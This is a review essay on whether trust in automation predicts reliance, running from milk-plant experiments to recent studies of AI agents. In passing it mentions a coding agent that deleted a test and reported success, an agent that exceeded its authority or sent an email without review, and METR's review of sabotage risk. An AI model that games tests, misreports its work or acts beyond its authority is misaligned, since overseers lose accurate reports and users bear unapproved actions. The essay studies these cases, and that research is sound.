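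Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Cotra (2026), who works there, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra says evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own view, which would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from friendly ones, but grants that redactions make this impossible to do perfectly. The November assessment falls well short of this standard, though not by METR's choice.

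Others doubt the evaluators themselves. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to allow it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't address social ties. The October review publicly contradicted much of Anthropic's reasoning, which is some evidence of independence, though a reviewer could be frank about a report and still have no power to stop anything.

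Outside review, like the inspection of a lift, therefore moves trust to people and institutions, which Baier and Ryan consider the proper objects of trust anyway. This is often an improvement, because a few specialists can look into a reviewer's funding, compare its past findings with later incidents, or ask for a second opinion on behalf of millions of users. But reviewers also rely on evidence from public use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The pooled record of everyone who uses a model can be strong evidence even though one person's clean record is weak evidence.

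### Designing for mutual dependence

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who work on robots and human-machine teams, start from the work rather than anyone's attitude. They propose that designers identify how the person and the machine depend on each other, and build the system to support that. A designer breaks the job into small parts and asks, for each, whether the person or the machine can do it alone, and whether the other could help. The answers show what each needs from the other. Johnson and colleagues group these needs under *observability* (each can see what the other is doing), *predictability* (each can anticipate what the other will do) and *directability* (each can influence the other's actions).

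An agent arranging a conference can search for hotels on its own, but only the organiser knows that two of the speakers use wheelchairs. The agent therefore has to show the organiser its shortlist before it pays, and the organiser needs a way to change the criteria without starting again. A designer who asked only how much the organiser should trust the agent might have added a reliability score instead, which wouldn't have helped the organiser find accessible hotels.

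The proposal partly answers Benk and Sokol, because the person and the machine can revise the goals as they work. But the organiser still has to judge the agent, since she must choose which of its 40 steps to look at. She also needs its reports to be accurate. A readable summary can still be misleading, as it was for the programmer whose agent deleted a test and reported success.

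## How strongly trust predicts reliance

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how closely trust in older automation is related to its use, with widely varying results. One model of operators in a simulated milk plant accounted for up to 86.5% of the variation in their use of automatic controllers, while an average across ten papers suggests that trust accounts for about 2%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the model followed the same people from trial to trial and included factors besides trust, whereas the average is based on comparisons between people.

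### The pasteurisation plant

Most of the founding experiments used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes the version that Muir and Moray built. Raw milk runs from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that comes out between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk goes round again. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible, always controls the heating by hand, and can either set the pump by hand or leave it on automatic. After a run, the operator rates the pump by making a mark on a 100-millimetre line.

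The task suits the question well because operators are free to choose, and the experimenter controls when the pump goes wrong and so knows exactly how well it works.

Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments with this plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's output. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise preferred to work by hand.

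The samples were tiny, though. Patton lists two correlations between trust and use from these experiments, 0.71 (from the second experiment) and −0.16, each for six people. If 0.71 is a correlation across six independent people, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.24 to 0.97, so it is compatible with anything from a weak negative relation to a nearly perfect positive one.

John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), also supervised by Moray, reported four more experiments with a pasteurisation plant. (Lee and Moray's well-known 1994 paper has the same title.) In the first, faults lowered trust gradually over several trials. In the second, trust and self-confidence together were related to how operators divided the work between themselves and three automatic controllers. The third repeated this with different faults. The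 fourth was about which information operators used, and they checked automation more often when they distrusted it.

The results differ when operators are compared with one another. For Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, Patton lists correlations of −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17 between trust and use, based on 18 people. In so small a group, none of these can be distinguished from zero. If anything, the operators who trusted the automation more used it less, yet Lee and See cite the study as evidence that trust affects reliance.

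The pasteurisation experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, described earlier, also supports a link between trust and use. It suggests that the strength of this link depends on whether people think they are dealing with a machine or a human colleague.

### What the time-series model explains

The figure of 86.5% comes from the second experiment in John Lee's thesis. A time-series model predicts what a person will do on one trial partly from what happened on earlier trials. This one had several ingredients, which Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, list as the difference between trust and self-confidence, the operator's previous use of automatic control, and a bias particular to each operator. In simplified form:

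use now = *a* × previous use + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + chance

Here *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. John Lee reports that the model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. These percentages are for all the model's terms combined, so they don't show how much trust contributed.

Previous use could account for much of the explained variance. Suppose an operator uses automatic control on half of all trials and has a 90% chance of repeating her previous choice on any trial. The correlation between her use on one trial and the next is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its square is 64%. A model that predicted her use from the previous trial alone, with no measure of trust, would therefore explain 64% of the variance, which is within the reported range.

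Previous use and personal biases may both partly reflect trust, so we can't conclude that trust contributed almost nothing. An operator may have started using the controller because she trusted it and then kept using it, in which case her earlier trust would explain part of the effect of previous use. In the third experiment, the personal biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation, which seem much like what Hoff and Bashir later called dispositional trust.

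In Gao and Lee's model, a controller's performance changes the operator's belief about that controller, and the belief gradually changes trust. The simulated operator switches between manual and automatic control only when trust minus self-confidence passes a threshold. Gao and Lee compared the model's results with data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange-juice plant for 38 four-minute trials, with faults sometimes in the automatic control and sometimes in the manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in four conditions.

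Gao and Lee's model, however, calculated trust from the timing and size of the faults, not from people's trust ratings. Its good fit therefore shows that trust could link faults to people's use of the automation in this way, but not that a person's stated trust predicts what they will do.

They also tried changing one setting at a time in the condition where the fit was 79%. When they made trust follow belief immediately, the fit dropped only to 77%. When they set the threshold to zero, so that simulated operators switched modes as soon as trust rose above or fell below self-confidence, the fit dropped to 6%. That drop probably exaggerates the threshold's importance, because they left the other settings as they were. But real operators had usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and the model needed a threshold to reproduce that. Reluctance to switch seems to have mattered much more than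 how slowly trust changed.

### How lag can hide a link

Trust changes more slowly than performance, and use can change later still. Both delays make trust look like a worse predictor than it is. Suppose that an operator's trust starts at 0.80, the controller's performance falls to 0.50, and each trial closes 30% of the gap between them:

new trust = old trust + 0.3 × (performance − old trust)

Her trust falls from 0.80 to 0.71, then to 0.65 and 0.60. (These numbers are invented. Gao and Lee note that a rate of 50% fitted the data well in an earlier plant experiment.) In this example, her self-confidence stays at 0.68, and she changes modes only when her trust is more than 0.05 above or below it. After three bad trials, the controller recovers to 0.80, and she can see this even while working by hand.

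| Trial | Controller's performance | Her trust | What she uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Automatic |

On the second trial she uses the controller when her trust is 0.65, but on the fifth she refuses it when her trust is 0.70. The correlation between trust and use across these seven rows is about 0.55, which would suggest that trust accounts for 31% of the variation in her use. But her self-confidence was constant, and her trust and previous mode fully determined what she did.

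Time-series models are useful here because they can account for such delays, unlike a study that asks people about their trust only once, at the end.

The example also depends on her seeing the controller recover, and people who work by hand often can't see that. In the orange-juice plant, every trial started in automatic mode, so even people who preferred manual control regularly saw how the controller was performing.

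### What failed to replicate

A later attempt to repeat the 1996 experiments, which are among the most cited in the field, failed to reproduce their finding about the order in which trust develops. FORRT's entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt and gives the outcome as "failed" without naming the finding, so a reader could mistake this for a failure to replicate the link between trust and use.

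Muir had expected faith to come last, but in 1996 she and Moray found it first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, found neither order. Dependability predicted overall trust best throughout. (Faith here means expecting the pump to cope with situations that the operator hasn't seen.)

To test the order in which trust develops, researchers ask people at several stages how predictable and dependable the pump is, how much faith they have in it, and how much they trust it overall. They then check which of the first three ratings best predicts overall trust at each stage. This test doesn't measure how much people use the pump. Trust could affect use strongly or not at all, whatever order it develops in.

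*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports two more experiments with a rebuilt plant, the second with engineering students like those in the original. In both, dependability was the best early predictor, and predictability and faith followed later. Researchers have proposed or found several orders, but none of the newer experiments supports faith coming first.

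The new results come from small groups too. Jieun Lee, whose thesis describes one replication in full, recruited 12 male students. A power analysis had suggested that ten would be enough to detect the early link between faith and trust, but three students let the simulated plant crash, which left nine. The ratings were also closely related to each other, so the "best" predictor could easily vary from one small sample to the next. The evidence against faith coming first is fairly good because the result recurs, but the evidence that any other particular factor comes first is weaker.

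Muir and Moray's operators had mostly worked by hand, but those in the thesis kept the pump on automatic for 60% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the condition. In a typical condition, the mean was 64% and the standard deviation was 46 percentage points. If 64% of the runs had been entirely automatic and the rest entirely manual, the standard deviation would have been 48, so nearly every run must have been either almost all automatic or almost all manual.

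Average trust stayed between about 73 and 85 out of 100 in all nine conditions, even though the pump or its display was faulty in eight of them. When trust ratings vary this little and use is nearly all or nothing, the correlation between them depends heavily on a few people.

### Comparing one person with another

Patton looked for studies that had asked people how much they trusted an automated system and separately recorded how much they relied on it. Patton had expected a moderate correlation, but the average was 0.15, and the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Squaring 0.15 gives about 0.02, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in reliance.

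If people are divided evenly into high and low trust, and evenly into heavy and light users, a correlation of 0.15 between the two divisions means that 57.5% of the high-trust group are heavy users, compared with 42.5% of the low-trust group. The gap between the two percentages equals the correlation. If 0.15 is instead the correlation between trust and use before they are divided, and both follow bell curves split at their midpoints, the gap is a little smaller, about 55% against 45%. Someone guessing which people would use a system most from their trust alone would do slightly better than chance.

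This average is less solid than it looks, because Patton's 25 correlations between trust and use, compliance or reliance come from only ten papers, and the same people often appear more than once. One paper supplies two correlations for 360 people and three more for groups of 120, who may be the same 360 divided into three. Another supplies four correlations for one group of 98. Averaging the correlations within each paper first, so that each paper counts once, raises the overall figure to about 0.23, or 5% of the variance, which is still small but more than twice the earlier 2%.

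Patton points out that one paper reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant one between trust and compliance. This omission may make the average slightly too high, while random noise in the measures would make it too low. If noise made up a fifth of the variation in both trust ratings and recorded use, a true correlation of 0.19 would appear as 0.15.

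The result also varies with what the researchers recorded.

| What the study recorded | Correlations listed | Range | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: acting on an alert or recommendation | 10 | −0.22 to 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Reliance: not acting while the system is silent | 9 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Use: having the automation on | 6 | −0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 |

Eight of the 25 correlations are negative, and four of those eight come from the founding studies by Muir and Moray and by Lee and Moray. All nine correlations with reliance are positive. The samples overlap too much for a formal comparison, but the pattern is plausible because an alert gives a person something to check and silence does not. Their opinion of the system may therefore matter more when it is silent.

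That would fit the evidence on monitoring. Patton's average correlation between trust and how much people look at the automation is −0.31, excluding the study that required clicking. Trust therefore accounts for nearly 10% of the variation in monitoring, several times its share of the variation in use.

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* and found that people looked at the automation less often if their trust rested on its performance. Trust based on how it worked, or on what its designers intended, had no such relation to looking. This makes sense because a good record gives people a reason to expect that the next glance will reveal nothing new, while approval of the designers' aims does not. An overall trust score may therefore weaken the measured link with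 monitoring by mixing in the other two kinds of trust.

### The same person over time

A low correlation between people is compatible with a strong link within each person. Consider three operators who use the same controller in a week when it works badly and in a week when it works well. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Trust in the bad week | Use in the bad week | Trust in the good week | Use in the good week |
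|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 60% | 60 | 90% |
| Ben | 55 | 45% | 75 | 75% |
| Chloe | 70 | 30% | 90 | 60% |

From the bad week to the good one, each operator's trust rises by 20 points, and each uses the controller for 30% more of the time. But in either week, the operator who trusts the controller most uses it least, and the correlation between trust and use across the three operators is −1.

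Ordinary differences between people can explain this. Chloe may think highly of the controller but seldom need it because she does the job very well by hand. Ana may give low ratings to everything but know that she is slow without help. Questionnaires also have no fixed unit, so one person's 60 may be another's 80. These lasting differences outweigh the effect of trust when researchers compare people with one another, but cancel out when they compare each person with themselves.

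Lee and Moray's work may be a real example of this. The correlations across their 18 operators were slightly negative, but changes in trust and self-confidence within operators helped the model track changes in their use of automation. Patton and Wickens, who reviewed the correlations, rightly conclude only that more trusting people don't necessarily depend on automation more. That matters to an employer who plans to use a trust questionnaire to predict which staff will use a new system, but less to one who wants to know what will happen if everyone's trust drops after a failure.

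### Army aviators and railway signallers

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and other newcomers. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators, who had about 2,200 flight hours on average. Each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications at the same time. Automation could take over any of these tasks, and was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others.

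Before the trials, the aviators answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they answered another about their trust in this system. Ranes and colleagues recorded when an aviator switched the automation on unprompted (delegation), when they accepted a prompt to switch it on (compliance), and how long it stayed on (reliance). Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust automation also trusted this system more. But neither kind of trust predicted delegation, compliance or reliance, and none of these relationships came close to statistical significance.

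The type of task did predict delegation. Aviators delegated resource management on 59 of 68 occasions and tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. Workload also predicted compliance. Aviators rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no clear difference to how much they used it.

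Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour. It may be one, but 17 people are too few to establish it. In a simple comparison across 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, a study of this size would detect it less than one time in ten, and it would take about 350 people to have an 80% chance. Finding nothing is therefore what one would expect whether trust has no effect or the small effect in Patton's review. (Repeated trials help somewhat with trust in the system itself, but not with an aviator's general tendency to trust, which the study measured once.)

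The design also favored the other influences over trust. Every aviator faced all four tasks, which allowed comparisons of the same person's choices across tasks. But a single trust rating covered the automation for all four tasks, so it can't explain why someone delegated tracking and kept communications. Without separate ratings for each function, we can't tell whether the aviators trusted the tracking automation more than the communications automation, or trusted both equally and delegated tracking because it needs constant attention.

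There is little evidence from real workplaces, but some comes from railway signalling. In the study of UK signallers described earlier, a researcher sat with them for 90 minutes at a time and noted every five seconds what they were doing. Signallers could intervene by setting a route before the automatic system did. Because some workstations are busier, the researchers ranked signallers by how much they intervened compared with others at the same workstation.

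Signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree with the statement "I trust ARS" (Automated Route Setting) than those who intervened most. The difference corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, far above Patton's average. That figure is probably too high, because it leaves out everyone between the 8 signallers who intervened least and the 5 who intervened most. The researchers also tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity. Nine of those 57 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance alone, so there is probably a real pattern, but any single result could be due to chance.

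Signallers who intervened less also said they better understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, but they didn't rate its competence differently from the others. Understanding might therefore have both increased trust and reduced intervention, with trust itself having little effect on intervention. Trust also didn't differ between signallers who monitored the system a lot and those who monitored it a little, although the laboratory studies would predict a difference.

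The researcher watched one signaller twice at the same workstation. Trains reportedly ran smoothly both times, but the signaller intervened far more on one occasion than on the other. He filled in the questionnaire only once, so his answer can't explain the difference. His trust or something else may have changed between the two visits.

### Whether trust causes the reliance

Even a strong correlation within one person wouldn't show whether trust causes reliance. Ana's trust and use both rose in the good week, but the controller also performed better, which could have raised each separately.

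*Mediation* studies try to separate these possibilities. According to Patton, studies by Chancey and colleagues (2015 and 2017) and Hussein and colleagues (2020) found that trust mediates the relation between a system's reliability and people's dependence on it. At least part of the effect of reliability on dependence therefore appears to pass through trust.

Suppose researchers give some people a controller that is right 70% of the time and others one that is right 90% of the time. The better controller raises average trust by 20 points and average use by 12 points. Among people with the same controller, each extra point of trust is associated with 0.4 points more use. The increase in trust then accounts for 20 × 0.4 = 8 of the 12 points of added use, and the other 4 come from the controller's effects on things other than trust.

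The 0.4 is the weak step in this calculation. The researchers assigned the controllers, so they can be confident that the controller caused both the 20-point and the 12-point differences. But they didn't control how much people with the same controller trusted it. Perhaps some people noticed more of its errors, and so rated it lower and used it less. The calculation would attribute 8 points to trust even if the ratings were only a by-product of what people had noticed. Using the controller more may also have led people to trust it more. Patton rightly says that these studies don't support strong conclusions about trust and dependence.

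A better test is to change what people believe about a system without changing the system itself. When Bowden and colleagues did this, trust and dependence changed together. The new belief may have affected dependence directly rather than through trust, but for many practical purposes that hardly matters. If changing people's opinion of a system changes how much they use it, that opinion is worth measuring.

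People's opinions may also change more than their behaviour. In experiments that varied reliability, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. An improvement that raised trust by 20 points out of 100, for example, should raise dependence by about 10 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because questionnaire points and percentage points of use are different units, and a different questionnaire might give a different ratio.

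Still, there are good reasons to expect trust to change more than use. Marking a higher number on a scale takes little effort, whereas using a system more means changing how one works. Someone who already relied on a mediocre system because they were too busy to do without it can also trust a better one more without using it more. If a company improves its software and trust ratings jump, use will probably change less.

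## Whether the finding holds for AI systems in use

Records now show what very large numbers of people do with AI agents, but they don't measure trust. Most studies that measure trust are small or ask about imaginary agents.

### What experienced users do differently

The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750.

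Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions behind them did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

The rise in automatic approval looks like Lee and See's feedback loop between trust and use. Anthropic says the rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". But Muir and Moray found that operators monitor automation less when they trust it, which would imply fewer interruptions.

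Anthropic attributes the rise to a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step in advance seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This change could in principle account for the whole rise. If people interrupted 1% of turns when approving each step and 21% when approval was automatic, the average would rise from 5% to 9% as the share of work on automatic approval rose from one fifth to two fifths, even if nobody behaved differently within either mode. A gap that wide between the two modes seems unlikely, so something else has probably changed as well. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may set harder tasks or have learned when to step in.

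An interruption isn't necessarily a sign of distrust. In a large sample of interruptions that Claude sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that people who dislike a product stop using it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 200 use automatic approval from the first day and 800 never do. If 120 of the first group and 180 of the second are still there at session 750, the share using automatic approval has risen from 20% to 40% even though no one changed their behavior. The most experienced users were certainly unusual. Everyone in the data had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

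Anthropic also found that the longest turns got longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious projects, and improvements to the product may also have contributed.

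Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. As in the pasteurisation experiments, people may have been responding directly to how well the machine worked.

### Approval fatigue and convenience

People may also turn on automatic approval because answering requests is tedious. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of requests. Over time, many stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the company calls *approval fatigue*.

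Suppose a programmer gets 60 approval requests from an agent in an afternoon and spends ten seconds on each. Answering them takes ten minutes in total, but she also can't leave her desk or concentrate on anything else. If she has been clicking "approve" without reading, turning the requests off removes almost no protection and frees her afternoon. She may do this without having changed her opinion of the agent.

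(The 93% figure doesn't prove inattention by itself. If 93 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reader will also approve 93. What matters is whether people refuse the right seven.)

Fatigue also makes the records harder to interpret. Someone who approves every request without reading it relies on the agent about as much as someone who has turned the requests off, but only the second person appears in the records as letting it act without approval. New users may therefore rely on the agent more than the 20% suggests.

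To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic handed many approvals to another AI model, which checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as unauthorised by the user. In tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority. Anthropic considers the check a substantial improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. Users may now also let the agent run because they expect the check to catch its mistakes, even if they trust the agent no more than before.

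The usage records are therefore consistent with the older finding but don't test it. Researchers could test it by asking the same users how much they trust the agent after 10, 100 and 750 sessions, and checking whether those whose trust had risen were the ones who switched to automatic approval. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, so researchers would have plenty of behaviour to compare with the answers.

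### Twenty professionals and a coding agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) did measure trust. They watched 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company work with the same coding agent. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

As stated in the instructions, the data didn't record whether anyone had left, so participants had to make up their own definition of a leaver. They might count everyone with long hours and few meetings. But if hours and meetings are also the model's inputs, it only relearns that rule. Its accuracy can be 90% or more without showing anything about who resigns. This mistake is called *label leakage*, and the agent makes it by default when given only the instructions.

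Before starting, participants rated their trust in AI for data science, with and without human oversight, and how comfortable they were delegating such work. Those with higher scores finished more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53). But trust had no clear relation to how complete or valid their work was. Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of those models had label leakage, and none of those eleven participants noticed.

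If the older finding holds, people who trust the agent more will hand over more of the work. Ma and colleagues asked participants beforehand how involved they usually stay when they work with AI, on a five-point scale, and then rated how involved they actually were. The two ratings matched only weakly. On average, people with little data science expertise were about one point less involved than they had said, while experts' involvement was close to what they had said. The comparison is a little unfair, because participants had described their usual work and many found this task unfamiliar.

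Ma and colleagues also published each person's trust score and way of working. Contrary to the older finding, the people who delegated most trusted the agent less on average. The 13 who left the agent to build the model had an average score of −0.21, and the six who steered it through the work averaged 0.68, on a scale where the average participant is at about 0. One other person declined to build anything.

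Expertise probably explains much of this. Five of the six who steered were experts, and experts tended to trust the agent more. An expert can trust the agent and still see what needs correcting, while a novice who distrusts it may have no other way to do the task. The participant with the lowest trust score, a designer, said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." Her notebook was 63% complete, and she rated her confidence in it at the lowest point on the scale.

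Expertise may not be the whole explanation. Among the eight experts, those who steered also trusted the agent more than those who delegated, though that compares five people with three.

Lee and See's model could explain the designer's behaviour, since it allows for people using a system they distrust when they have little confidence in themselves. The study still limits the older finding, because it suggests that trust may be a poor guide to how much people will delegate when their levels of expertise differ. Two of the four trust questions were directly about comfort with delegating, which should have made a link between trust and delegation easier to find. But the study covered 20 people at one company, with half an hour each, and Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies.

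### Relying on a source one trusts less

Some people rely on AI because they find asking a person worse. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students for at least an hour each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering from people and from AI. Some of the explanations were wrong, and sometimes the labels showing whether a person or AI wrote them were swapped.

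The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because the staff had taught the material and knew where students get stuck. But they seldom asked the staff for help, for fear of looking incompetent. They expected AI to make mistakes, especially in mathematics, but used it a great deal because it was available at two in the morning and they could ask without being judged.

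This is close to Baier's example of the shop where people keep buying food they no longer trust. The interviews show how convenience and embarrassment could outweigh trust when people choose between two sources of help. Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance "may operate independently", but eight interviews are too few to support that. The students described their habits, but nobody recorded how often they used either source.

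The interviews also compare different sources of help. Students may use AI often because it is convenient, even if they trust it less than a teaching assistant, and still use it more as their trust in it grows. The interviews therefore limit the claim that people rely most on whatever they trust most, but they don't test whether more trust in AI leads to more use of it.

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) directly recorded people's use of an AI assistant. They gave 73 undergraduates 16 small tasks on a website, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Twenty-three did every task by hand, 25 could also ask the assistant to do any of them, and 25 were told to use the assistant as much as possible.

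Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but found no such drop. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when looking something up or deleting something, 0.35 when creating something and 0.25 when updating something. These differences could easily be due to chance. Students may have been relaxed about deletions because the posts and users weren't theirs and because the assistant took them straight to a page where they could see the result.

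Some students used the assistant for many jobs and others for hardly any, and these differences between people made up about half of the variation in use. Telling students to rely on it raised average use only modestly. Dizon and colleagues suggest that a lasting tendency to trust machines might explain the differences between people, but call this a hypothesis because they didn't measure trust. Habit or a preference for typing over clicking would also explain them. In studies of older automation, trust correlated only weakly with use (0.15 on average). The study of students doesn't test that finding, but I'd be surprised if trust explained most of the differences in their use of the assistant.

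### What people say they would delegate

By far the clearest link between trust and delegation comes from a survey. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI about hypothetical AI agents. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, including travel, health and personal finance, and each person rated one from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. People rated how much of the task they would want the AI to do, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), and how much they would trust it, from 1 to 5.

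Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, after adjusting for factors including expected savings, privacy concerns and whether the person had used AI for that task before. Someone whose trust is two points higher would want to delegate about one step more, such as "a lot" instead of "a moderate amount".

In a second analysis, which treated the answers as ordered categories, one extra point of trust roughly tripled the odds of wanting more delegation. About 41% of all answers were "a lot" or "the entire amount". Tripling the odds would raise that share to about 68%.

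People were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support to AI, and they also trusted it least in that area. Privacy worries made no clear difference once the analysis included the other factors.

These results support the older finding for intentions, but they don't show whether people would act on those intentions. There are good reasons to expect trust to be less closely linked to actions. Each person answered both questions within a few minutes, about an agent that didn't exist. Someone who has just said they would trust an agent completely with a travel booking will probably feel some pressure to say they would let it make one. The two answers also partly measure the same thing, because wanting an agent to do a task is close to what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman mean by trusting it. In Yu's meta-analysis, too, trust was more closely related to what people intended than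 to what they did.

A measure of how much people want to delegate can also miss the conditions they attach. One person wanted the AI to work autonomously but to let them approve major changes. Wheeler and colleagues say that participants often favoured this kind of arrangement, but only 8.8% of the classifiable written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. People may not think to ask for this control until an agent has done something without their approval.

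### When the agent sends the email

For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science undergraduates each do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

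| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because the agent sent it without showing it to anyone. All 20 students brought this up. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which people accept that the agent did the work competently but wish it had asked first.

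Pochampally and colleagues argue that demand for approval depends more on whether an action is irreversible and visible to others than on how much is at stake. Submitting the wrong file could hurt a student's grade, yet the file task had the lowest demand for approval. But the agent only named the file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The email task was the only one in which the agent's action reached another person, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which feature of that task caused the reaction.

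The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a less satisfactory result. The link between trust and wanting approval depends entirely on the email task. Across the other four tasks, trust hardly varied, and students didn't ask for more approval where they trusted the agent less.

The study supports Lee and See's view that trust can be specific to a function, since the same students trusted the same agent more for some functions than for others. It did not test whether trust leads to reliance, because everyone had to use the agent for every task and gave their ratings afterwards. If the students had been free to write the next email themselves, the study could have shown whether those who had lost the most trust chose to.

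These students also said they wanted control over an irreversible action, but the students in Dizon and colleagues' study didn't avoid using the assistant to delete something. Both results may be right, because an email to a professor is more embarrassing to get wrong than a deletion on a practice website. Still, it would be risky to design an agent on the assumption that people will avoid delegating whatever they say they want to control.

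### Plans that look right

Showing people the agent's plan before it acts seems like an obvious remedy, and it follows Muir's old advice to make a machine's workings easier to see.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something like this with 248 people and six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. The study compared the results when people took part in the planning, the execution or both with the results when they left the agent to work alone.

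People who took part could repair faulty plans and correct errors, which could improve the results, but on some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part did not make them better at trusting the outcome only when it was right. It also took more mental effort and made them less confident in their decisions.

He and colleagues think that plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Suppose a plan for a business trip has four steps: search for flights, pick the cheapest, enter the passenger's details and pay. Each step is sensible, so reading the plan makes the traveller feel that they understand how the agent works, which Lee and See count as a basis for trust. But the cheapest flight lands an hour after the traveller's meeting starts, and the plan doesn't mention the meeting, so the traveller may trust the plan without noticing the conflict.

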